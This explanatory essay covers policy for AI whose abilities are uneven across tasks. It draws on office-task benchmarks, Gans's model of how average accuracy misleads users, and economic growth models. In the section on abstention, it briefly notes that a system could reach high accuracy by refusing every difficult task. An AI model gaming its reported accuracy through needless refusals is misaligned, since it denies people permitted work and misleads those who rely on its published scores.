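# Policy for AI that is transformative in some fields and ordinary in others

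## Uneven AI and the policy question it raises

Uneven capability, which many writers call jaggedness, is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks that differs markedly from the human pattern. An AI system with this pattern can outperform nearly every specialist at one task and fail at another that most adults find easy. This complicates policy because laws, budgets and long-term plans often treat AI as one technology at one stage of development, while such a system is much more advanced in some fields than in others.

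Examples of both extremes appeared within one week in November 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had produced it with an unreleased version of Anthropic's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent programs had checked an exported copy, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work toward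 the full-scale counterpart. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A week before the proof's release, the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted a proof in about 2035, though Mowshowitz adds that many forecasters there seldom update their predictions.

Kahn (2026) covered the proof in his *Fortune* newsletter of 24 November, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, and wrote in the same issue that many AI models "remain poor at basic office tasks".

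The proof is settled, but how poor the models are at office work depends on the test. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes ShellBench, a test that came out the same day. Each of its 100 everyday tasks gives an AI agent (a model that can use software and take many steps by itself) a short request and an untidy collection of emails, receipts and spreadsheets. The best models finished about six tasks in ten, and several others finished about four. Models do better on narrower tasks. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 420 requests that each stay inside one business function, such as finding the head of a department and switching on that person's out-of-office message. Pass rates across 124 combinations of model, supporting software and interface ranged from 22.6% to 76.4%, with a median of 67.9%.

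AI does much worse on spreadsheets, at least in *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026). The paper's 70 requests concern whole files, in which a filter may hide the row that matters or a label may appear only in a pasted diagram. An answer passes only if it meets all of about eleven criteria. Gemini 4 Argon, the best of 20 configurations, passed 38.3% of attempts. That figure is low partly by design, because the professionals who wrote the tasks started from work that AI had already failed to do for them. All three researchers also work for Surge AI, a data vendor that gains when models still have room to improve.

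*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) set the longest assignment, a simulated nine-hour workday at an invented company with 15 simulated colleagues. A day counted as solved only if the agent met every responsibility and did nothing forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days, and 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. Kahn's phrase therefore fits most of the models, but it fits the best one only loosely. "Poor" is an odd description of a system that solves seven days in ten, though an employee with that record would not keep the job.

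### An old observation and a newer word

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests but could not match the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve these skills, so people find them effortless even though they require far more computation than abstract reasoning, which is recent and which people do badly.

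Moravec described a clear divide, with reasoning on one side and sensing and moving on the other. The newer term, "jagged", describes a less orderly pattern. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and their co-authors wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" in 2023, in an experiment with management consultants. Toner, who works at a policy research centre at Georgetown University, credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with spreading the term in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk of October 2025. Karpathy's own phrase, from 2024, was "jagged intelligence", and one of his examples was a chatbot that could solve hard mathematics problems yet judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. Toner explains that among tasks that seem about equally difficult to a person, some fall well inside what a model can do and others fall outside it.

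The change makes rules harder to draft. A legislator can write a statute that separates physical work from desk work, but it is much harder to write one when the boundary falls between two requests that look alike to the person making them.

### The human yardstick

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, turn the image into a measurement. They begin with a capability profile, which lists a system's performance task by task or skill by skill instead of giving one score. For each task they subtract the human average μ from the system's score x and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

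z = (x − μ) / σ

The result is the number of standard deviations by which the system beats or trails people. Their worked example uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model of 2025. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, it scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, so z is 1.99. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 it scored 41% against an average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so z is −1.02. (Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75% on the puzzles, which puts it above the average person.)

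A peak is a task or field where a system performs far above the human baseline. A weak spot is a task where it falls below the baseline, and weak spots are often close to tasks the system does well. The general floor is the level a system reaches on every skill measured, including its worst. On these two tasks alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro's floor is its puzzle score.

All of these terms depend on the choice of baseline. Morris and colleagues compare the mathematics score with an expert group and the puzzle score with the human average. If they compared the mathematics score with adults in general, it would be a much higher peak, even though the model's mathematical ability would be the same.

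People aren't equally good at everything either, so Morris and colleagues use groups of people as the baseline, though groups are also better at some tasks than others. They call a system smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern. Even a weak system is smooth if it trails people by the same margin at every task.

*On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) argues that AI whose abilities are uneven in ways unlike people's is more worrying than AI that is simply weak, because existing institutions may not be able to handle it. Coey's example is a system that is good at explaining bioweapons and bad at judging moral intent. Professional licensing shows how much institutions rely on the way skills go together in people. An exam tests only a small part of what a doctor must do, but it works because a candidate who passes can almost certainly also do things it doesn't test, such as noticing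 that someone has swapped two patients' files. When an AI system passes the same exam, we learn much less about how it will do on other tasks.

### Capability, reliability and use

Writers use "uneven" to describe three different things about AI. A system may be able to do some tasks but not others, and it may be less consistent at some of the tasks it can do. Sectors of the economy also differ in how much they use AI, regardless of what it could do for them.

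AI agents are capable at office work but a good deal less reliable. Rubio-Licht reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, completed 75% of tasks in one ShellBench test and 49% when the testers repeated it two more times. The lower figure is probably the share of tasks that the agent completed every time. If so, about a quarter of the tasks are ones it can do but not reliably. Many of the failures look like lapses. The agent left out information in 51% of them, and in 87% of those cases it had already collected that information.

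A person who delegates a task from that middle band needs to know the system's local reliability, meaning how likely it is to be right on that task rather than on average. A calibrated user can tell which tasks the system does reliably and relies on it only for those.

Low reliability does little harm where results are easy to check. Coey's example is scientific work in which one correct proof, or one material with the desired properties, is enough, however many attempts failed before it. Alpöge and Claude needed to be right only once, and Lean could confirm that they were, but no comparable tool exists for checking a quarterly budget.

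The use of AI does not simply follow from what it can do. Economists call the share of an occupation's or a country's work that AI could affect its exposure, whether or not anyone there has used the technology. Adoption is actual use by firms or workers, measured by surveys or usage records. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note that AI systems master new tests year after year while their economic effect seems to grow more slowly. They attribute part of the gap to the tests, which favour work that is easy to grade and which developers sometimes train their models to pass. When they tested models on the regular work of their research group, Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects, the leading models scored 65% on average.

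Workplaces may account for another part. Toner describes a colleague who manages a research centre's money within a university. The work is not a great intellectual challenge, but it involves several awkward web portals, partly outdated guidance documents, and knowing whom to ask for an exception. Very little of that exists as text that someone could paste into a model. Such a job can have high exposure to AI and almost no adoption. It is also likely to contain a weak link, a step that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits total output. If an approval takes two weeks, software that fills in the form in one minute instead of an hour barely changes when the money moves.

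### What counts as transformative

Discussions of long-term AI policy often use the phrase "transformative AI", but its best-known definitions largely ignore uneven effects across fields. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. In 2020 his colleague Ajeya Cotra defined it as software that would make the world economy grow roughly ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. This definition assumes away differences in adoption. That is reasonable for forecasting when sufficiently powerful software will exist, but it serves governments poorly because they have to deal with how hospitals and tax offices actually use software.

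*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) classifies transformative AI by the breadth and depth of the change it causes. Narrowly transformative AI causes a practically irreversible change that stays mostly within one domain or sector, such as warfare or education. Transformative AI, without a qualifier, causes such a change across most important aspects of life and society, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI causes change on the scale of the industrial revolution. On this scheme, AI can be transformative for mathematicians and mundane for accountants in the same year. Transformative here means changing a field's methods, output or risks as deeply as a major past technology did, and mundane means useful in the way ordinary software is, without deeply changing the field.

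The narrow category also has weaknesses. It does not specify how wide a domain must be, so anyone who divides domains finely enough can find one that AI has transformed. People recognise irreversible change after it has happened, so a statute cannot easily use it as a condition. Regulators also cannot tell from the label whether to act. Mathematics may need no regulator even if AI transforms it, while a chatbot used for everyday conversation may need one because it could harm a single vulnerable user.

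### Three decisions

Governments have to decide what an AI rule should apply to. A use-based rule applies to particular uses of AI, such as driving or prescribing drugs, whatever else the model can do. A whole-model trigger applies to a system once one measure of it passes a limit. The familiar measure is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first training stage. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to coordinate a slowdown in AI development, partly in response to the Riemann proof.

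The choice between the two kinds of rule depends on whether abilities rise together. Kahn explains why the proof alarmed some researchers. They reason that a system that can settle the Riemann hypothesis can probably also substantially improve the design and training of AI models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes a narrower claim, that the methods should carry over to anything one can definitely test, in which he includes AI research. The narrower claim is easier to believe, since it also fits the spreadsheet case. Developers can train against a clear test, but there is no clear test for knowing which of two tabs the finance department trusts. If Yudkowsky is right, one strong result in mathematics is good evidence about other testable fields, some of them dangerous, but weak evidence about payroll.

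Policymakers also have to decide when a rule should start to apply. Coey points out that waiting until a very uneven system matches people even at its worst skill is close to the opposite of prudent, because by then its average and best performance will be far beyond the human level. Acting as soon as its best skill reaches that level would be too early, since AI that could prove a theorem would then trigger rules for appointment software. Whether a regulator should watch a system's best or worst performance depends on the harm in question. Best performance matters when someone wants help with a weapon, because they may need only one success. Worst performance matters when a chatbot is talking with a person in crisis, because one failure can do irreparable damage.

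Governments still have to decide where to direct public effort first. Toner warns against extending a trend to its end point and planning as if it had already got there. She prefers to ask in what order capabilities arrive, how long the gaps between them last, and how intensively people can exploit each one. A ministry that took her advice might fund defences in a field where AI has just become strong, or the slower job of removing bottlenecks in a public service where capable software goes unused. These projects need different staff and run on different timetables, and few ministries could start both in the same year.

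## A model of why average accuracy misleads users

Any organisation choosing an AI system is likely to look first at the system's average score on a public test. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026), an economist at the University of Toronto, works out when that average leads to the wrong decision. The paper treats the choice as a problem of missing information, because users seldom know how reliable the system is on a given task.

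### Errors between known points

The model places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has one correct answer, a number, and the answers follow a random walk (Brownian motion) along the line. The difference between the answers to two tasks averages zero, and its variance equals the distance between the tasks. Knowing one correct answer therefore helps a lot with nearby tasks and hardly at all with distant ones. Gans adapted this set-up from Carnehl and Schneider's *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021), a model of research in which each finding reduces uncertainty about the questions around it.

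The AI system has the correct answer only at certain points, which lie at random along the line with an average density of λ per unit of length. For a task between two known points the system interpolates: it draws a straight line between the answers on either side and reads off the value. If the known points are a and b, the expected squared error at x is

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two neighboring ones. It reaches 0.5 in the middle of a gap of length 2, and 2 in the middle of a gap of length 8. The system's guesses are the best possible with the information it has, so all the unevenness in the model comes from where the known points lie.

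A user who relies on the system at x gets the payoff

U(x) = 1 − σ²(x) / q

and doing without AI is worth 0. The parameter q is the error at which the user breaks even. A lower q means higher stakes, or answers that are harder to check. Someone drafting a party invitation has a high q, and someone calculating a drug dose has a low one. The user may know the system's average error but cannot see σ²(x), which is the model's version of local reliability.

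### Why users land in the wide gaps

Gans explains the central result with a bridge. The known points are its pillars, and the planks between them sag more on longer spans. Half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, so an engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. But a walker covers only a fifth of the distance on short spans and four-fifths on long ones, so the average span weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the walker can tolerate 6 metres at most, the engineer will wrongly conclude that the bridge is safe. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains why people who turn up at a bus stop at random tend to arrive during one of the longer gaps between buses.

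Randomly placed pillars make the effect stronger. The gaps between them have a mean length of 1/λ and a mean squared length of 2/λ². A task picked at random falls into a gap with a probability proportional to the gap's length, so the mean gap that a user lands in is the mean squared length divided by the mean length:

(2/λ²) / (1/λ) = 2/λ

The gap containing a user's question has an average length of 2/λ, twice the average over all gaps. Within a gap of length X the average error is X/6, so users face an average error of (2/λ)/6 = 1/(3λ). A test with one question from each gap would give an average error of 1/(6λ), half as much.

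Users who cannot see local reliability have to adopt or reject the system as a whole. Adopting it gives them an expected payoff of 1 − 1/(3λq), so they should do so only if q is at least 1/(3λ).

Suppose λ = 1 and q = 0.25. The mean error is 1/3, so an uninformed user who relied on the system for every task would expect 1 − (1/3)/0.25, or about −0.33 per task, and should refuse it. A manager who relied on the test with one question per gap would see a mean error of 1/6, expect about +0.33 per task and buy the system. Gans predicts this over-adoption whenever q is between one and two times the error measured on such a test.

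A calibrated user, who can see σ²(x) before deciding, relies on the system only where the error is at most 0.25. These are the tasks in gaps of length 1 or less and those near the ends of longer gaps, which together make up about half of all tasks. The average gain is about 0.26 per task, counting tasks done without AI as zero, even though the uninformed user was right to refuse the same system.

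The same formulas give the payoffs at other densities, with q still at 0.25:

| Density λ | Mean error users meet | Payoff implied by a test with one question per gap | Payoff from using the system for everything | Payoff to a calibrated user | Share of tasks a calibrated user gives the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −1.67 | 0.14 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.26 | 50% |
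| 2 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 78% |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 96% |

An uninformed user either refuses the system or uses it for everything, whichever gives the better result. Calibration adds 0.26 to that result at λ = 1 and only 0.01 at λ = 4. Its value peaks at the adoption threshold, λ = 1.33, where it is about 0.34. Gans concludes that human review is most valuable when a system is almost good enough. That holds for an organisation that is free to drop the system. If staff have to use it whatever its quality, review is more valuable the worse the system is (0.60 per task at λ = 1), because it also prevents the losses from using a bad system.

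### Scaling, and where developers add knowledge

Developers improve AI partly by scaling, which means using more data, more computing power and larger models. Here scaling raises λ. Doubling the number of pillars turns spans of 2 and 8 metres into spans of 1 and 4, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Random gaps behave the same way because their standard deviation equals their mean at any density, so the gap a user lands in is still, on average, twice the mean gap. Doubling λ halves the average error but leaves the worst errors just as large relative to the average.

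This result is only about ratios. A user with fixed stakes cares about absolute error, and in the table that user's problem has nearly disappeared by λ = 4. Unevenness still matters if people give systems riskier work as they improve. The payoffs depend only on the product λq, so halving q exactly cancels a doubling of λ.

Developers can also choose where to add knowledge. On the bridge, one new pillar cuts the average span from 5 metres to 3.3 wherever it goes. The walker's average falls from 6.8 metres to 3.6 if the pillar goes in the middle of the 8-metre span, but only to 6.6 if it goes in the middle of the 2-metre span. Both placements improve the score equally on a test that weights every gap equally, so the test gives developers no reason to choose the more useful one. Koyejo et al. (2026) study the same incentive with a different model and show that the harm from a benchmark depends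 on how well each item matches what people value, how easily developers can improve on it, and how much performance on it varies.

### Learning where a system works

A user might become calibrated by trying the system out. Gans models a careful learner who believes that similar tasks have similar reliability and always tests the system where the uncertainty is greatest. After t tests, the largest remaining uncertainty is at most proportional to γ/t, where γ is the most information that t tests could yield about how reliability varies across tasks. The growth of γ depends on how rough that variation is and on how many ways tasks can differ. If the variation is about as rough as a random walk, and slowly growing terms are ignored, halving this limit takes four times as many tests when tasks vary in one dimension and about 2,000 times as many when they vary in ten. A clerk who handles one standard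 form could become calibrated in weeks, while a researcher who asks about everything might never do so.

Gans calls this a speed limit on mastery, though a ceiling on remaining uncertainty guarantees a minimum pace and allows a faster one. His other argument gives a stronger reason to expect slow learning. Cautious users try the system only on tasks where they already think it is safe, so they get no new evidence about the rest. Someone who stopped giving a system spreadsheets a year ago won't notice that a new version handles them well, and won't benefit until something prompts another try. Gans calls this an abstention trap. His proof assumes that updates never make the system worse at any task. If they sometimes do, some of the old caution is sensible.

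People may also attend more to how often a system fails than to which tasks it fails on. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that people bid less for an AI tool's help after seeing more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard tasks.

### When the test and the work differ

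The January paper implies that a test that weights all tasks equally always overstates the performance of a system whose knowledge is uneven. A later version from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), makes the claim conditional. Losses are higher in deployment than on the benchmark exactly when an organisation uses the system most for the tasks it handles worst.

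Suppose a system fails on 2% of drafting tasks and 20% of spreadsheet tasks, and a benchmark contains equal numbers of both. The system will fail on 11% of the benchmark, but on 16.4% of tasks at a firm whose work is 80% spreadsheets and 5.6% at a firm whose work is 80% drafting. Relying on the benchmark would make the first firm too confident and the second too cautious. Gans therefore treats an audit of the organisation's own mix of tasks as an investment to weigh before committing to a system. Such an audit can also point to targeted repairs whose value is not visible in a public benchmark.

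Tests do differ from work in practice. *TerminalWorld* (2026) draws 1,530 tasks from real use of the command line, the text interface through which programmers control computers. Routine jobs such as managing cloud infrastructure are severely under-represented in Terminal-Bench, an established test of the same skills. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compares test questions about climate with questions people ask chatbots. The tests concentrate on science and looking up facts, while users want broader, practical knowledge and structured explanations. These comparisons establish only half of the condition in the later paper, because they don't show that AI does worse on the neglected tasks.

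A mismatch matters less for choosing between systems than for deciding whether to use one at all. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proves a bound on how much a mismatch can distort a comparison of two systems. The bound grows with the distance between the test's mix of difficulty and the intended mix, and with how sharply the difference between the systems changes as tasks get harder. If one system leads by the same margin at every level of difficulty, the wrong mix does not distort the comparison. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension approximates AI systems' scores on 39 benchmarks well. This is compatible with the model in this section, where a single number, λ, drives every average and users still run into gaps. A buyer can therefore use such scores to pick the best system on the market even when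 relying on that system would be a mistake.

### How far the assumptions hold

The model places tasks on a single line mainly for convenience. With more dimensions, the gaps become regions around each known point, and a random task is still more likely to fall in a large region than in a small one. Gans shows that this bias persists, though not necessarily with the exact factor of two. He does not estimate λ or q for any real system, so the payoffs in the worked case illustrate the direction of the effect but not its size.

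The rough landscape makes the paradox milder. If answers changed smoothly from task to task, interpolation across short gaps would be almost perfect and errors would be even more concentrated in the long ones. A more serious difficulty is that the model measures error as the distance between a number and the right number, which doesn't suit much real work. For example, a contract clause that is nearly enforceable may be worth no more than one that is plainly void.

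Random coverage is the least realistic of the three assumptions, because gaps in AI knowledge follow a pattern. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) found that damaged language models lost facts with rare answers first. This held for every model on both recall tasks, and undamaged models already answer such questions less accurately. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserted two unusual tasks into training data at controlled frequencies and trained models of several sizes. Only the larger models learned the tasks when they were rare.

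If systems tend to fail on topics that are rare in their training data, weak spots are easier to anticipate than they are in the model, and scaling may make coverage more even as well as denser. People who mostly ask about things that many others have written about may find a system better than its benchmark score. Organisations whose routine work, like the university finance job that Toner describes, leaves little text behind are most likely to find that the system is worst at their most common tasks.

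### Disclosure, abstention and certification

Gans wants providers to report performance by category of task, so that each organisation can apply its own weights. The January paper also recommends reporting the spread across categories and separate results for rare, serious failures. Capability profiles such as those Morris and colleagues propose could supply much of this information. With category scores, the spreadsheet firm above could have worked out its 16.4% before buying. Category scores would help less with unevenness inside a category, because they don't show which of two similar-looking spreadsheets the system will get wrong.

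Abstention deals with that problem more directly. A system that declined a task, or passed it to a person, whenever its local error exceeded q would give an uninformed user the same payoff as a calibrated one. The provider would also have to publish how often the system declines, since it could achieve high accuracy by refusing every difficult task. The right cut-off varies with q, so a developer cannot set a single cut-off that suits both the party invitation and the drug dose. The benefit also shrinks as the system's estimate of its own error gets noisier, until the user is no better off than someone with no information.

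Many systems offer an alternative to declining a hard task, a slower mode that uses more computation. Gans treats this mode as a second, imperfect clue to the answer. Suppose again that λ = 1 and q = 0.25, that the clue's own error is 0.25, and that it costs 0.1 per task. A calibrated user would take the quick answer where the local error is below about 0.09 and use the slower mode from there up to an error of 2.25. Fewer than one task in a thousand would have a larger error. But the calculation assumes that the clue is equally good on every task. If the slower mode has gaps of its own, many of the tasks it seemed to rescue will still go wrong.

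A regulator who certifies a system makes a blanket decision for many users, and so faces the same problem as an uninformed user. With λ = 1, a regulator who tested one question per gap would approve any use with q above 1/6, although users break even only at q = 1/3. Drawing the test questions from records of actual work would correct this. Average error can also rank systems wrongly when large errors do disproportionate damage. Gans adds a penalty that grows with the square of the error and compares a system with lower average error to one that makes fewer extreme errors. When the stakes are high enough (q below a certain threshold), the second system is the better choice. A certificate therefore needs to specify a use and its stakes, which favours use-based rules over one pass mark for the whole system.

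This model covers errors that harm the user. Gans notes that when errors harm other people, such as patients, providers may pursue high published averages and invest too little in preventing the worst failures, which is a reason to consider liability law as well as testing. The model also leaves out deliberate misuse, where the danger comes from the system's correct answers.

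## Economic models of a technology that is strong at only some tasks

A user who gives AI only the tasks it does well still has to get the rest done some other way. If the finished product needs every task, the slow ones limit how much the user gains. Many economists' forecasts of AI's effect on growth depend on this limit, and their forecasts differ on how long it will last.

### When a product needs every step

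Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI speeds up half of that work a thousandfold. Those 50 hours shrink to three minutes, but the other 50 remain, so the team can finish about two projects in the time one used to take. In general, if AI speeds up a share s of the work A-fold and every product needs its steps in fixed proportions, output per hour rises by

gain = 1 / (s/A + 1 − s)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. The term 1 − s is the share of time spent on weak links. The gain cannot exceed 1/(1 − s), however strong the AI becomes.

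Producers can sometimes work around a slow step. A manufacturer that can simulate designs for almost nothing may run thousands of simulations and build fewer prototypes. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when steps must be combined in fixed proportions. At an elasticity of 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, each step keeps a constant share of total costs however cheap it becomes. If a step with cost share s becomes A times as productive, overall productivity rises by a factor of A^s.

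| Share of work AI speeds up | Fixed proportions, A = 10 | Fixed proportions, A = 1,000 | Elasticity 0.3, A = 1,000 | Cobb-Douglas, A = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 32 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 24 | 501 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 314 | 933 |

If AI speeds up half the work and tasks must be done in fixed proportions, raising the speedup from 10-fold to 1,000-fold adds only about a tenth to output. At a 1,000-fold speedup, raising the share of work sped up from 90% to 99% multiplies output by about nine. Moving from fixed proportions to Cobb-Douglas, which lets producers substitute between tasks, multiplies it by about sixteen when the share is 50%. AI's strength at its best tasks therefore matters a great deal only if producers can substitute easily or AI speeds up almost all the work. A finance ministry cannot forecast tax revenue just from news of superhuman AI in some field.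 It also needs to know how much work the AI doesn't speed up and whether firms can avoid that work.

### How easily can producers substitute?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. One reason is that most of the many estimates of how easily firms substitute machines for workers lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates include the effect of firms handing new tasks to machines, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower.

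Their other evidence is the history of computing. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, that share should have risen. Jones makes the same point in a remark quoted in the Conversable Economist blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), noting that the owner of an ordinary desk is not 100 million times more productive even though the desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s.

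This is good evidence about computers that follow instructions but weaker evidence about AI, which may take over tasks that earlier software could not do. The difference matters because the results depend heavily on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti calculate the effect on GDP if AI did a third of the economy's work, or roughly half of what workers are now paid to do, with infinite productivity. GDP would rise by only about 18% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5, and it would more than triple at 0.75.

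Their calculation also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so workers freed up by AI add nothing elsewhere. If all the freed resources could move to the remaining work without loss, the gain at 0.3 would be about 78%. The actual gain depends on whether analysts can become electricians or nurses, so growth forecasts depend partly on retraining and licensing.

### From one project to a whole economy

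Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago. They start from an earlier model by Joseph Zeira, which uses the Cobb-Douglas assumption. Its long-run growth rate is g/(1 − α), where g is the rate of general technical progress and α is the importance of the automated tasks. If g is 1%, raising α from a third to a half raises growth from 1.5% to 2%. But American growth and capital's share of income stayed fairly stable through the twentieth century, even though firms kept automating.

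Aghion and his co-authors therefore set the elasticity below one. Machines then make automated goods cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and the slow-improving work takes up more of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Growth ultimately depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth is steady, and workers still receive about two-thirds of income when they have almost no tasks left. A different pace of automation would give a different result, and Aghion and his co-authors acknowledge that economists don't know enough to choose between them.

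Jones and Tonetti try to measure that pace. In their model, each task goes to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. Switching to a machine brings no gain at first, because the two cost the same at that moment. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving quickly and people don't. If American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. On this account, automating more tasks has mattered far more than improving the machines on tasks already automated.

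The weak point in Jones and Tonetti's analysis is how it measures automation. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated them in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The model projects future growth under two scenarios. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private economy, annual growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. In the second scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060, at which point the model is no longer usable, unless some essential tasks always need people.

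Critics mostly accept the logic of these models but dispute the timing. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap between economists and AI executives largely to how seriously each group takes such bottlenecks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. This disagreement is about how soon AI can do the last difficult tasks, which another theorem would not settle.

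The harms of AI could arrive quickly even if its benefits arrive slowly. Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), points out that weak links may bring the risks forward, because damage to a single link can cause large losses. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before it raised national income much.

### A forecast that barely depends on weak links

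The lowest well-known estimate comes from Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which finds that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. The paper uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the productivity gain is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on them. For example, if AI cut the cost of 5% of all work by 15%, productivity would rise by 0.75% in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and estimated 0.7 points a year.

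When savings are this small, substitution hardly affects the result. In the 5% example, the fixed-proportions and Cobb-Douglas formulas both give about 0.8%. Acemoglu's figure is low because he expects AI to affect few tasks profitably and to save little on each. His method suits a decade in which AI is ordinary in most fields, but not an economy in which AI does a third of the work at almost no cost.

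### Inside a job

The growth models cover little of what happens to a person who does both the fast and the slow tasks. Gans and Goldfarb study this case in *O-Ring Automation* (2026), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The paper's production function multiplies together the quality of every task, so poor work on one lowers the value of the whole output.

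Suppose a worker has nine hours for scheduling, document review and negotiation. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the three qualities. Spending three hours on each gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If a machine takes over scheduling at quality 2, worse than the worker's 3, the worker can spend 4.5 hours on each of the other two tasks, and output rises to 2 × 4.5 × 4.5 = 40.5. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus effect. A machine of quality 1 would instead cut output to about 20.

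Automating one task also changes whether automating the next is profitable. Suppose the machine's quality is 4 and each automated task costs 56 units of output. Automating one task leaves the firm with 81 − 56 = 25, less than the 27 it gets without automation, but automating two leaves 144 − 112 = 32, so the firm automates two tasks rather than one or none. At a quality of 3.9 it would automate none, so a small improvement in the machine can change a job abruptly.

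Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when a job's tasks depend on one another, the usual exposure indices, which add up tasks one by one, overstate how many workers AI will displace. Workers' income can rise, because good automated work makes the remaining human work more valuable. But Gans and Goldfarb's model multiplies the quality of the tasks together with no ceiling, so a machine ten times as good at scheduling would raise output tenfold, which is implausible. The model therefore suits modest automation better than AI that is extremely strong at some tasks.

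Higher output per worker does not necessarily mean more jobs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026) that lawyers whose jobs were 90% automated might simply have less work. Under the fixed-proportions formula, each lawyer could handle up to ten times as many cases, so employment would fall unless clients wanted ten times as many.

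Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, also considers the number of tasks in a job. A firm has far more reason to invest in automation when a job has only one task, because automating it saves the whole wage. If the firm automates one task out of twenty, it still needs the worker. Long-haul truck drivers have low exposure on many indices and management consultants have high exposure, but Imas thinks the drivers are in more danger because most of their job is a single task.

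### Do uneven systems complement workers?

Morris and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole AI systems, though they offer no data. They hypothesise that a very uneven system is more likely to complement workers, since people keep a valuable advantage wherever it is weak. They suggest that a more even system may have little effect on jobs until it becomes more cost-effective than human labour, and then replace people quickly and on a large scale.

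Trucking shows why the hypothesis needs narrowing. A system that could only drive would be extremely uneven, yet it could replace drivers outright. The effect on a worker depends on whether the system is weak at essential tasks in that worker's own job. This is partly addressed by Morris and colleagues, who suggest measuring unevenness against the task lists that governments keep for each occupation.

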